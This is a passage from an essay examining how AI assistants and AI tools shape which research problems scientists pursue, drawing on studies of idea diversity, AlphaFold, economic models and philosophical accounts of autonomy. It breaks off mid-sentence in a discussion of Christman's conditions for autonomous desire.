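Here are the figures for the human ideas and six of the nine models.

| Source | Bridges in machine learning | Bridges in natural science | Distance from human motivations | Entropy of motivations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
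| Human papers | 14.0% | 10.2% | – | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8% | 34.5% | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7% | 35.2% | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8% | 24.3% | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.5% | 38.1% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.9% | 54.2% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.3% | 45.2% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

More than a third of even the closest models' motivations would have to change to match the human mix. More reasoning did not help. When Chen and colleagues turned on reasoning mode, the share of bridges rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

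A set of ideas could lack variety without the individual ideas being vague or poor. GPT-5.4-mini rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific and less formulaic than the human ones, though Sonnet still proposed far more bridges. A student who saw only one of Sonnet's ideas would have no reason to suspect a pattern.

The wording of the ideas supports this finding. Chen and colleagues reduced each proposal to one sentence and compared the main verbs in ideas from people and from two of the models. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the model ideas and 2.35% of the human ideas. People much more often proposed replacing one part of an existing method or separating two things that others had mixed together. The two models also resembled each other more than either resembled the human researchers, so switching to a different company's assistant may add less variety than a user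 would expect.

### How far to trust the comparison

The prompt may have encouraged bridges, because it described the model as skilled at "synthesizing ideas from existing literature" and asked it to identify gaps and synthesise them into a motivation. Chen and colleagues tried a version with more neutral verbs on two models. The share of motivations that were bridges fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the original verbs explain little of the difference.

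However, the neutral version still gave the model a few papers, asked for gaps and told it to base its idea only on those papers. Connecting the papers is a natural response to that request. A human researcher may instead have started from a failed experiment or a puzzling measurement and found some of the papers later. A better test would give researchers the same papers and instructions, or ask the models for ideas without giving them any papers.

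Another objection is that the human ideas came from published papers, while the AI ideas were first attempts. Researchers had already dropped projects that failed and revised the others, and reviewers had rejected some of what remained. If people also start with many bridges and abandon most of them, the comparison exaggerates the difference between human and AI ideas.

Suppose 47.1% of people's first ideas were bridges, which is the lowest share for any of the nine models. For selection alone to reduce that share to 12.1% among published papers, a bridge would need to be about six and a half times less likely to survive as a bridge than other ideas are to survive. Selection that severe is possible, since it is much easier to suggest connecting two fields than to make the connection useful. Selection probably explains some of the difference, but it would be surprising if it explained all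 of it.

The labels, which GPT-5.4-mini assigned, are another source of doubt. Two of the researchers checked 150 of them and agreed closely with the model, but they could see its labels while judging, which tends to increase agreement. Still, ordinary labelling mistakes seem unlikely to explain a difference as large as 12% versus 47%.

Finally, the results do not show that a model has less range than a person, because the human ideas came from thousands of research teams, while each model was a single source. One scientist's ideas might also be narrow, perhaps narrower than a model's. The comparison is more relevant when thousands of people who would have had different ideas all consult the same model.

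### When many people use one assistant

People usually adapt an assistant's ideas instead of copying them, so researchers also need experiments with users. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) recounts the best-known one, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser's 2024 study of short stories. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another. Other researchers found the same clustering when people used ChatGPT to generate ideas. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch analysed one brainstorming task in 2025 in which people had to invent a toy using a fan and a brick. Several of those who used ChatGPT independently chose the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

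Ideas taken directly from a model show a similar pattern. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared human and AI ideas in five datasets from four studies, and the AI ideas were less diverse in all five datasets. Cohen's d ranged from 0.38, which is fairly small, to 5.5, which is extremely large. The models were GPT-3 and GPT-4, and newer ones may produce more varied ideas. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found that models from 2026 gave somewhat more diverse research ideas than their 2025 versions when they received only a topic.

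Although other experiments have found that AI makes a group's ideas less diverse, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues found that frequent exposure to AI examples made them more diverse. It did not make individual ideas more creative. In their experiment, first reported in 2024, more than 800 people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing a few examples from earlier participants, ChatGPT or both. Participants wrote their own answers, without an assistant to develop or finish them.

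The stage at which an AI assistant contributes seems to strongly affect how varied people's ideas are as a group. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors. Some wrote without AI, some received ideas from it, and others had it refine their own ideas. Receiving ideas made the metaphors less diverse as a group, though it generally raised individual writers' ratings. Having the AI refine people's own ideas preserved the diversity. Non-native speakers contributed more variety than native speakers when they wrote alone or had the AI refine their ideas, but this advantage was not detectable when the AI supplied the ideas.

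People can also recover variety by continuing to work. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that people gradually moved away from the AI's first suggestions during an open-ended exchange and regained much, though not all, of the lost diversity. Experiments in which people receive one suggestion and then stop may therefore exaggerate the problem, but people in a hurry may also stop after one suggestion.

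*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) studied how diversity changes as more of a population adopts the same assistant. It found that closer back-and-forth between person and assistant can help preserve diversity, and so can assistants that behave differently from one another.

The papers people give an assistant to read also affect how varied its ideas are. Wang and colleagues generated 45,000 research ideas with ten models and compared five ways of selecting papers for a model to read. When a model produced several ideas from the same eight papers, they were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas it produced from the topic alone. But when the researchers pooled ideas based on different sets of papers, four of the five methods increased diversity, by 10.2% to 18.1%. An assistant would probably give the geography student and her classmates similar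 projects if they all began with the same reading list. It might give them a wider range than it would from the topic alone if each of them brought papers that the others had not read.

Apart from the study by Wang and colleagues, which involved no human users, these experiments mostly concern stories, metaphors and products. Research topics could converge less, because a doctoral student spends weeks choosing one and has to show that the project is new. But they could also converge more, since students in one field read many of the same papers and want to please the same reviewers.

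### How every idea can improve while the set narrows

An AI assistant can improve individual ideas while making them less varied as a group. If it gives everyone one of the same few good ideas, it will help most people, particularly those whose own ideas were weak. Raters who see one idea at a time will give higher scores, because they can't see how many other people had the same one.

A field can still lose even when each student's chance of success improves. Suppose ten students choose ten unrelated projects, each with a 10% chance of an important result. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Now suppose an assistant raises each student's chance to 15%, but all ten choose the same project and succeed or fail together. The field's chance of an important result falls to 15%. If the students had split up among three unrelated projects, each with a 15% chance, the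 field's chance would be about 39%.

Real projects are rarely exact copies, and ten versions of one study can be useful for checking its result. Variety among bad ideas has no value. If the assistant raised each student's chance of success from 1% to 15%, the field would do better even if everyone chose the same project, because ten unrelated projects at 1% would have less than a 10% chance of producing any success. So whether narrowing is harmful depends on how much better the shared ideas are.

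Individual students have little reason to solve this problem. A student who gives up the assistant's 15% project for a 10% project of their own takes the whole loss, while the benefit goes mostly to the field. Competition could give them a reason, since a researcher who knows that many others will have the same idea may look for a different one. But the researcher would have to know what the assistant has told everyone else.

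### Whether researchers take up AI ideas

The quality and variety of AI-generated ideas affect the direction of research only if researchers work on those ideas. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists acknowledge using language models widely for literature review, writing and coding. Such reports don't show how often a project began with an assistant's suggestion. Authors may not mention the suggestion, and some may not remember it.

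The execution study comes closest to a direct test, because researchers spent about a hundred hours on each idea and several later developed their projects into paper submissions. But Si and colleagues paid them $20 an hour, plus a $600 bonus for finishing, and assigned the ideas at random. Random assignment made the comparison between human and AI ideas fair, but it meant that nobody chose an idea over one of their own.

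In a direct experiment, a research team could ask new doctoral students to write down the projects they were considering, then randomly give each student a list of ideas from an AI assistant, a list from experienced researchers, or no list. A year later, the team would record what each student had spent time on and how varied the projects in each group were. Comparing the groups would show how often a suggestion replaced a student's earlier plan and how often it helped a student who had no plan.

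Counting adopted ideas would still miss some of an assistant's influence. A biologist who uses one only for literature reviews might never take a project idea from it, but the papers it selects could determine which gaps in the research she notices.

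## Lower costs: how AI changes which problems are worth taking on

An assistant can change what people work on without suggesting anything to them. If it makes some kinds of work easier but not others, people have a reason to move towards the work it makes easier. The geography student could ignore the assistant's list of projects and still end up choosing the satellite project, because she knows the assistant can write the code.

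Suppose she could put a number on what each of her two projects would be worth. The table uses invented figures.

| Project | Value | Hours without AI | Value per hour without AI | Hours with AI | Value per hour with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants' bedrooms | 120 | 600 | 0.20 | 550 | 0.22 |
| Shade from satellite images | 80 | 800 | 0.10 | 260 | 0.31 |

The assistant saves 540 hours on the shade project, which is mostly programming, but only 50 on the tenants' project, which is mostly finding people and visiting them on hot nights. Before these savings, the tenants' project had twice the value per hour of the shade project, but now it falls well behind. The student still thinks the tenants matter more, and nobody has tried to persuade her otherwise.

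Whether she should switch depends on what limits her. Value per hour is the right guide for someone who is short of time and has plenty of similar projects to choose from. But a doctoral student may be able to take on only one project. If either would fit into her three years, the tenants' project is still the better choice, because it is worth 120 and the other is worth 80. With the assistant's help, she could also do both projects in 810 hours, about as long as the shade project alone would have taken without it.

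When something becomes cheaper, people shift towards it, which economists call the substitution effect. They also have resources to spare, and the change that results is called the income effect. The two can have opposite effects on which problems people choose, so only evidence can show whether people are drifting towards easy work, as Ting and colleagues fear.

### Forty years of AI in the natural sciences

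Scientists have used AI for decades, so there is a long record of what they studied with it. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (*Nature*, January 2026), analyzes that record. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

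To find the papers that used AI, the researchers trained a language model called BERT to classify papers by their titles and abstracts. They trained it first on papers from well-known AI journals and conferences, then on papers from a wider set of venues identified using the first version. Twelve experts labelled a sample of 1,320 papers without seeing the model's classifications, and they agreed with one another almost perfectly. Measured against their labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that really used AI with the share of AI papers that the model found. The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

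Hao and colleagues then measured how much ground the AI papers covered:

1. Another model turned each paper's title and abstract into a position in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together.
2. The researchers drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from the same discipline.
3. For each sample, they worked out the average position and measured the distance from there to the most remote paper. They call this distance the knowledge extent.
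4. They repeated the draw 1,000 times and compared the medians.

The AI papers' knowledge extent was 4.63% smaller. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. AI papers were also less evenly spread within the space they covered.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI also became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

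The paper's third main result is that researchers respond to one another less when they cite the same AI paper. If ten papers cite the same original paper, there are 45 pairs among them, and in each pair the later paper could cite the earlier one. Hao and colleagues counted how many of these citations were made and found 22% fewer when the original was an AI paper. They call this "lonely crowds", in which many people work around one popular paper without building on each other's work. Some of them may be duplicating each other's work without knowing it.

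When the researchers looked for reasons why AI use clusters in certain areas, they found it was almost unrelated to a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding, while the availability of data seemed to matter a great deal. The student's case fits this pattern. Satellite images of her city already exist, so an AI method can start analyzing them right away, but nobody has a database of temperatures in tenants' bedrooms. Hao and colleagues worry in particular about questions on the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are necessarily scarce.

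### What the 4.63% can and cannot mean

Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cover a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers from the same disciplines. Their statement that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied" suggests that science as a whole has narrowed by that much, but the comparison doesn't show this. AI papers make up less than one percent of the total, so they could hardly have narrowed the whole by 4.63%. If scientists wrote them in addition to their other work, science may not have narrowed at all. AI would have narrowed science if scientists left more varied topics to write these papers, but the comparison does not track such moves.

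The measure may understate the differences between AI papers, because abstracts that share technical terms such as "neural networks" can lie closer together even when their subjects are far apart. The knowledge extent also depends on a single remote paper in each sample, but the uneven spread of the AI papers supports the same conclusion and does not have this weakness.

"AI" here mostly means methods other than assistants. The most common methods across the whole period include support vector machines and principal component analysis, older techniques for classifying and summarising data. The researchers call their analysis of generative AI preliminary, though its results resemble those for earlier periods. They also count a scientist as not using AI if the scientist uses a chatbot to choose a topic or debug code but doesn't mention it in the abstract.

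The comparison between individuals has a further problem, since scientists who adopt AI differ from those who don't. Hao and colleagues classified scientists by whether they had published an AI paper, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. If AI had no effect on productivity and every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using it, someone with five papers would have about a 4% chance of counting as an AI user, and someone with fifty would have about a 31% chance. AI users would then look more productive even though AI hadn't made them so. Their advantage remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, which partly addresses this problem, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

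Individual AI papers can be original even if AI papers cover less ground as a group, as in the experiments where AI improved people's individual ideas but made them more alike. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, scored more than a million publications for creativity, which they define as novelty combined with later citations. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth, though this too is a correlation. Researchers who applied existing AI tools tended to combine old knowledge in new ways, while those who adapted the AI to their own problem more often introduced new concepts.

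### AlphaFold and the neglected proteins

Protein research is a better test because AI suddenly made one task in it cheap. Determining a protein's three-dimensional structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of structures predicted by AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind.

The predictions added little for proteins with experimentally determined structures, which made up about 8% of the roughly 570,000 in a curated database. For the rest, they were often the first structural information available. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, used this difference as a natural experiment. They counted papers about each protein from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers that reported structures, and compared growth in the two groups. For example, if papers about the solved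 proteins had grown by 10% and papers about the unsolved ones by 32%, the relative rise would be 20% (1.32 ÷ 1.10 = 1.2).

Before AlphaFold2, research on the two groups of proteins followed similar trends. Afterwards, research on the unsolved proteins rose 16% to 25% relative to the others, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers about several proteins at once. By 2024 this relative rise, which they describe as a "floodlight" effect, had reached 35% to 40%. Papers about previously unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it less likely that something else around 2021 caused the shift.

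Neglected proteins still get much less study than solved ones, which previously averaged between 9 and 18 times as many papers each. If the ratio was ten to one, a 25% relative rise in papers on neglected proteins would lower it to eight to one.

Hill and Stein also found no clear increase in early drug research on the unsolved proteins, measured by tests of whether candidate drugs bind to them, although this estimate is imprecise. Drug developers need to know what a protein does and whether it matters in a disease, which they cannot learn from its structure alone. Making one step of a project easier may not make the project feasible if the next step is still too hard.

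Structural biologists continued to deposit new experimental structures at about the same rate as before, even though predicting a structure now takes very little effort. Predictions are sometimes wrong and usually show a protein in only one state, so experiments still add information. Hill and Stein also suggest that experts may carry on with the work they trained for even when it is no longer the best use of their time. If so, making other work easier may draw people away from established work more slowly than the student's arithmetic implies, since she has no such habits yet.

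AlphaFold did make some of the biologists' work newly feasible. The usual shortcut in X-ray experiments is to start from the known structure of a similar protein, but unfamiliar proteins often had no similar protein with a known structure. For proteins with no detectable relative among the known structures, use of the shortcut rose by 21 percentage points from just under 50%. By the end of the period, researchers who used the shortcut without an experimental structure of a close relative started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

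Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, used the same release as a natural experiment and also concluded that AI can redirect scientists' attention.

These results do not necessarily conflict with the *Nature* analysis. Many AI methods need plenty of data about their subject, so they help most where researchers have already done a lot of work. AlphaFold learned from well-studied proteins but supplied information about the others, so it helped most where researchers had little to go on. Whether AI draws people towards familiar problems or away from them may therefore depend on which part of the work it makes easier. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, similarly expect AI's benefits to differ between biology, which has abundant data, and physics, which has few anomalies to explain, and between tools that help with design and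 tools that help generate questions.

A satellite project takes the student little effort because others have already done much of the work. An assistant that made it easy to recruit tenants, translate interviews and get permission for sensors would push her toward fieldwork instead.

### Weak AI and strong AI in economic models

Economists have tried to theorize when AI will encourage cautious research and when it will encourage exploration. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) builds on earlier work by Christoph Carnehl and Johannes Schneider. It models every possible question as a point on a line, where nearby questions tend to have similar answers. Scientists know the answers at a few points and have to guess in between.

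If two known answers are a distance X apart, the uncertainty about a question at distance d from one of them is:

uncertainty = d × (X − d) ÷ X

The uncertainty is zero at either end and largest halfway between, where it equals X ÷ 4. People who use research, such as doctors, act on a guess only when the uncertainty is low enough. Scientists earn credit according to how much a discovery improves such decisions. A discovery far from what is known can extend knowledge further, but it takes more effort and leaves a wider gap between it and existing knowledge.

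Now add an AI that fills gaps perfectly up to a certain width and cannot go beyond the known points. If researchers know a drug's effects at 10 mg and 50 mg, such an AI might predict the effect at 30 mg but not at 100 mg. Suppose the highest dose with a known effect is 50 mg, and that without AI a scientist would choose to test 90 mg next, a step of 40 mg. With invented numbers, the model allows three responses:

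- If the AI can fill gaps of only 5 mg, the scientist ignores it and tests 90 mg.
- If it can fill gaps of 30 mg, the scientist may test 80 mg instead, because doctors could then rely on the AI for every dose in between.
- If it can fill gaps of 60 mg, the scientist tests 110 mg, further out than before.

Gans calls this behaviour "working to the AI". A moderately capable AI can therefore make research less ambitious, while a very capable one makes it more ambitious. Gans does not regard the less ambitious research as a loss, because the shorter step produces knowledge people can use with confidence.

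The AI in this model helps the people who use research, not the scientists who do it. In another version of the paper, Gans considered AI that scientists use themselves. It lowered their costs within established areas and encouraged them to fill in existing knowledge, which is closer to what happened to the student. *Growth in AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) extends the argument to the whole economy. In its model, AI that can span only narrow gaps favours incremental research, which may help in the short run but slow the arrival of new ideas. If AI can span wide gaps, it favours exploration and faster long-run growth.

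*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents a rival model that predicts almost the opposite order. In it, firms innovate by combining existing ideas. Combining distant ideas is riskier but pays more if it works, and AI helps most with these combinations. But competitors also have AI and bring out the next innovation sooner, so each success earns money for a shorter time and a big risk becomes harder to justify. Under certain conditions, a little automation makes firms more adventurous and a lot makes them more cautious.

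The disagreement comes largely from the main force in each model, which is how far the AI can reach for Gans and how soon a rival will overtake for Bazzichi and colleagues. Both forces could affect the student. A better assistant would let her attempt something harder, but if a thousand others could map shade in a fortnight, she might hurry to publish something small before they do.

Gans's result also relies on the assumption that AI can only fill gaps between known answers. That was a common view when the paper appeared in 2025, but this year's mathematical proofs have made it harder to defend.

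### One source of advice for many teams

AI can also make particular methods easier to use, and teams working on different problems may then all adopt them. Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned in 2024 that scientists could believe they were exploring every possibility when they were exploring only those that suit AI tools. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates how this might happen.

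In the simulation, 100 research teams each face 20 yes-or-no decisions. A team developing a drug, for example, decides which prediction software to use, which animals to test on and how to involve patients in a trial. The value of one decision depends on several of the others, so a choice that works for one team can fail for another. In each round, a team may copy its most successful neighbour, try a change of its own or ask an AI. The AI advises on only 10 of the 20 decisions, such as the choice of software. For those, it recommends whatever the most successful team is currently doing, regardless of the asking team's other choices.

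This uniform advice reduced the diversity of the teams' strategies by 25% on average. When the AI's ten decisions had little to do with the other ten and teams consulted it in moderation, the community still often ended up with better strategies than it would have found without AI. When the decisions were closely connected, the advice brought little or no lasting benefit, and heavy use did harm. The advice was also riskier for teams that could explore many decisions themselves. It helped them improve quickly at first, but they often settled too early on a mediocre strategy and finished behind similar teams without AI.

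Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. Having the AI recommend the choices of a random team from the top tenth helped only when the problem divided neatly into parts. Advice that took account of each team's other choices helped under a much wider range of conditions, and at low levels of use it preserved or slightly increased diversity. Communities gained still more if teams spent their own efforts on the decisions the AI could not advise on.

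The personalised AI in the simulation knows a team's whole situation and can identify the best change for the team to make next, which no real assistant can do reliably. The simulation also concerns how teams solve a problem they already share, so it is at most an analogy for how people choose problems. If the analogy holds, an assistant that knew about the student's contacts in a tenants' association would give her more distinctive advice than one that knew only of her interest in heat.

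Reading also takes less effort with AI, but people may never learn about what their assistant doesn't read. In Chupilkin (2026), *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, 1,000 AI agents chose which papers to read from all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. All the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and saw every title and abstract. Half also saw how many earlier agents in their group of 100 had picked each paper.

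Agents who saw the counts chose 14.3 papers on average, compared with 17.3 for those who did not. Together they covered 73 of the 114 papers, compared with 90 for the others. In a second experiment, Chupilkin added five false selections to the counts of randomly chosen papers. Later agents picked these papers 60% of the time and the others about 14%. The most popular papers were still much the same with and without the counts, so the agents mainly reinforced preferences they already shared.

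Without any counts, 500 agents choosing independently still left 24 papers that none of them chose to read. Five hundred economists would almost certainly have covered more, because they have different specialties and these agents had none. A long list also took the agents no extra work, since they never had to read the papers. Giving each agent a particular researcher's interests would probably widen the coverage, but the experiment did not test this.

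### Choosing problems in mathematics

In October and November 2026, AI systems proved several conjectures that mathematicians had tried to settle for decades. The effort needed to prove a result has fallen further and faster than the effort needed for almost any other part of research, but people posed the problems that the AI systems solved.

*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026), an essay on AI-driven science, describes two similar cases from earlier in the year. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on a combinatorics problem for several weeks when Claude Opus 4.6 solved it in a few hours, after about thirty attempts. In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. The disproof used methods from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem.

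Someone also has to choose which open problems get computing time. A company that wants to demonstrate a model has good reason to choose a famous one, because experts already agree on what would count as a solution and know how hard it is. A mathematician might prefer an obscure question whose answer would tidy up a whole theory. Even if AI generates no questions itself, it could therefore change which answers mathematicians get first, and so what they can build on.

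So far, AI systems seem to propose new research questions less readily than new methods. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), only 10.5% of AI-generated ideas contained a research question absent from the papers the AI had started from. In mathematics and the natural sciences, the ideas almost always kept an existing question and changed the method. New questions were much more common in sociology and business.

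If proofs become easy to produce, the work around them becomes relatively more valuable, including deciding which statements are worth proving and inventing the definitions needed to ask good questions. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) makes a similar prediction about research in general, using an economic model in which AI "geniuses" can create new knowledge at a cost that rises with the distance from what people already know. In the short run, the model predicts, human geniuses will specialise in the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. This prediction holds only while they have that advantage.

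Understanding is one of two other reasons for human effort that would remain even if AI could prove anything. Jeannot compares AI-generated theories to a chess engine's moves, which grandmasters trust because the engine wins, even when they cannot explain them. Mathematicians can likewise be certain that a proof is correct without knowing why the theorem is true, and working that out may be worth a person's time.

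Proving a modest theorem also teaches a student how to judge what to try next, which reading an AI's proof does not. Jeannot fears that universities will train fewer people if AI can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years. A possible sign of this already exists in the natural sciences, where Hao and colleagues found that teams behind papers that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other teams. But smaller teams may suit the kind of project that uses AI, and the junior scientists on those teams were more likely than others to go on to lead projects.

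Mathematicians are still working out how to respond. Sylvia Serfaty, whom Jeannot cites, writes that mathematics has been an "artisanal" practice for more than two thousand years and that mathematicians must now climb into a "racing car". In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard for two days to discuss research in the age of AI. According to Planet Musings' *Proofs and Prompts* (2026), their five working groups dealt with how to evaluate and publish research, coordinated action, open-source tools, the formalisation of proofs, and collaboration with AI companies. The choice of problems was not the stated theme of any group, but it bears on most of them. For instance, when a journal decides how much a proof that took little effort is worth, it also influences which theorems people try to prove.

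### Who decides what becomes cheap

If people move towards work that AI makes easier, whoever decides which work becomes easier has some influence over what everyone studies. Jeannot makes this argument about the Genesis Mission, which the United States Department of Energy announced in late 2025. The programme connects supercomputers and AI systems across 17 national laboratories, with Nvidia and OpenAI among its partners, and aims to double scientific productivity within ten years. The plan is for AI agents to propose hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results.

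The programme's priorities include energy, materials, biology and physics relevant to defence. Climate science is not among them, which Jeannot considers deliberate given the administration's other decisions on climate research. Studying the climate is still allowed, but if research inside the programme becomes much faster, research outside it will look slow by comparison and may struggle to attract money and students. The infrastructure will also outlast the government that built it. Private partners also favour problems that computers can handle and that someone can profit from.

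Funding agencies, governments and fashions have always influenced what researchers study, as Jeannot accepts. Governments paid for the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, for example. But Jeannot argues that thousands of researchers could still follow their own curiosity despite this pressure, and that discoveries such as penicillin came from work that no committee had planned. A particle accelerator also makes some questions easier to study but not others, though it affects only one branch of physics, whereas a general research system could change the relative effort that questions require in many fields at once.

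This difference is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure it, and the programme is too new to have produced much evidence. AI could also weaken the funders' influence over what gets studied. Researchers with little money can now do work that used to require a team of programmers, and some will use that ability to study what no agency would pay for.

AlphaFold provides a little evidence that both AI developers and researchers influence which problems get studied. An AI company chose to work on protein structures, and when it released the predictions for free, researchers used them to study subjects that had interested them less before. But the developers excluded proteins from viruses for safety reasons and very large proteins because of the computing required. They also made no predictions for chains of fewer than 15 amino acids, the units that make up proteins.

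Hill and Stein used that last cutoff to compare short proteins on either side of it, none of which had an experimental structure before. Research grew much faster on the proteins that received a prediction than on those that did not. The estimate is extremely imprecise, with a plausible range for 2024 from about twice as much to 200 times as much, and it covers less than 2% of the proteins. Still, it suggests that a technical limit in a widely used AI system can affect what scientists study for years, even if the people who set it had no view on which proteins deserve attention.

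## What human authorship of goals could mean

A goal can be a person's own even if a supervisor, a friend or an assistant suggested it, but philosophers disagree about what makes a goal someone's own. Most of their accounts come from work on autonomy, or self-government, and concern desires and actions in general, so they must be adapted somewhat to apply to the choice of a research project.

Four hypothetical doctoral students can serve as test cases:

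- Assigned topic. A supervisor with a grant to study floods gives a student a project on street drainage. The student would never have thought of it.
- Top-ranked idea. A student asks an assistant to rank ten projects and takes the first. The student can explain why it is worth doing, can answer objections to it, and could have turned it down.
- Hidden steering. A company that sells satellite images has secretly paid for an assistant to favour projects that need them. A student who knows nothing about the payment takes up one of these projects and loves it.
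- Incomplete list. An assistant offers eight reasonable projects, and nobody meant to leave anything out. The student chooses freely, but the project this student would have liked best is not on the list.

### Origination

On the simplest account, a goal is a person's own if they thought of it. This is a sensible rule for credit, since a prize for an idea should go to whoever had it, but it is too strict for authorship. None of the four students came up with their project, so none would be its author, and the rule would not distinguish a student who happily accepts a supervisor's topic from one whom a company has secretly steered. The rule can also be too generous. Writers in the autocomplete experiments typed their own sentences about topics the assistant had raised, and could easily have believed the topics were theirs.

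It is also unclear how far back to trace an idea. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm took a similar thought about free action to its limit, holding that each of us, when we act, is "a prime mover unmoved". Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, objected that Chisholm gave no reason to think a rabbit moving its leg lacks this freedom, and no reason why anyone should want it. Similarly, if a project is interesting and the student understands why, it is hard to see what they would gain by thinking of it unprompted.

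Under a milder version, authorship would depend on how much the person has contributed. The student with the drainage topic might spend a year narrowing the question, dropping half of it and adding something the supervisor had not considered. The project then seems more the student's own because of the judgment they have used since, not because of where the idea began.

### Endorsement

Frankfurt's account starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as study drainage. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act, and "second-order volition" to mean wanting a particular desire to be one's will.

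He illustrates this with three drug addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it, so when he takes the drug, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. He could not stop if he tried, but he has made the desire his own by wanting it to move him. The wanton addict has no preference about which of his desires he acts on.

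A wanton can reason well about how to get what he wants without ever considering whether to want it. Similarly, a student could plan a project skilfully, with an assistant's help at every step, but never ask whether they want its goal to guide three years of their work. On Frankfurt's account, the goal would not be fully theirs, even if they had thought of it.

All four test students could meet Frankfurt's standard, because each may wholeheartedly want to be motivated by the project. That seems right for the assigned topic but much less convincing for hidden steering. Philosophers often raise this objection with a more extreme example from Alfred Mele. A dean wants a professor called Beth to work harder, so he has psychologists brainwash her into it. Beth is now devoted to her work and glad to be. *Threat from Manipulation Arguments* treats a case of this kind as an apparent counterexample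 to Frankfurt's conditions for moral responsibility.

Frankfurt considered a similar case and did not think it was a problem. In a footnote, he supposes that someone else deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. He says both may then be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who each flick a switch for the same light are each fully responsible for turning it on. If so, a company's influence on a student's goal would not by itself make the goal any less the student's.

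Another weakness is that endorsement can be careless, since Frankfurt allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. He also had to explain why a person need not endorse their endorsement, then endorse that, and so on forever. His first answer was that a decisive commitment settles the matter at every level. Later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed to satisfaction, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance". Many users could meet that condition just because their assistant is pleasant.

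*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) relies instead on a person's values, meaning what they judge worth doing rather than what they most strongly want. This distinction helps describe the geography student who still thinks the tenants matter more but drifts into studying shade because the assistant has already written the code. Her motive may differ from her values, or she may value finishing on time, in which case there is no conflict.

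Dworkin (1981) argues in *The Concept of Autonomy* that to be autonomous, people must identify with their motives, and the process of identification must also meet certain procedural constraints. In the epilogue to *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he contrasts people influenced by hypnosis or deception with people who have responded to true information and rational inquiry. When someone has been deceived, we think of another person as responsible for their conclusions. Dworkin considered the exact criteria unfinished work. Truth alone is not enough, since the AI-written histories that slightly shifted readers' opinions were factually accurate.

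### History

Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, looks at how a desire formed instead of how it fits with a person's other current desires. He imagines a woman whose culture has taught her that women should only be humble companions to their husbands. She moves to a place where she could live independently, and her abusive husband tells her she is free to leave, but she does not want to. Even if she fully endorses her desire to stay, Christman thinks she is unfree, because her upbringing never let her weigh her emerging values against reasonable alternatives.

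He proposes four conditions for a desire to be autonomous:

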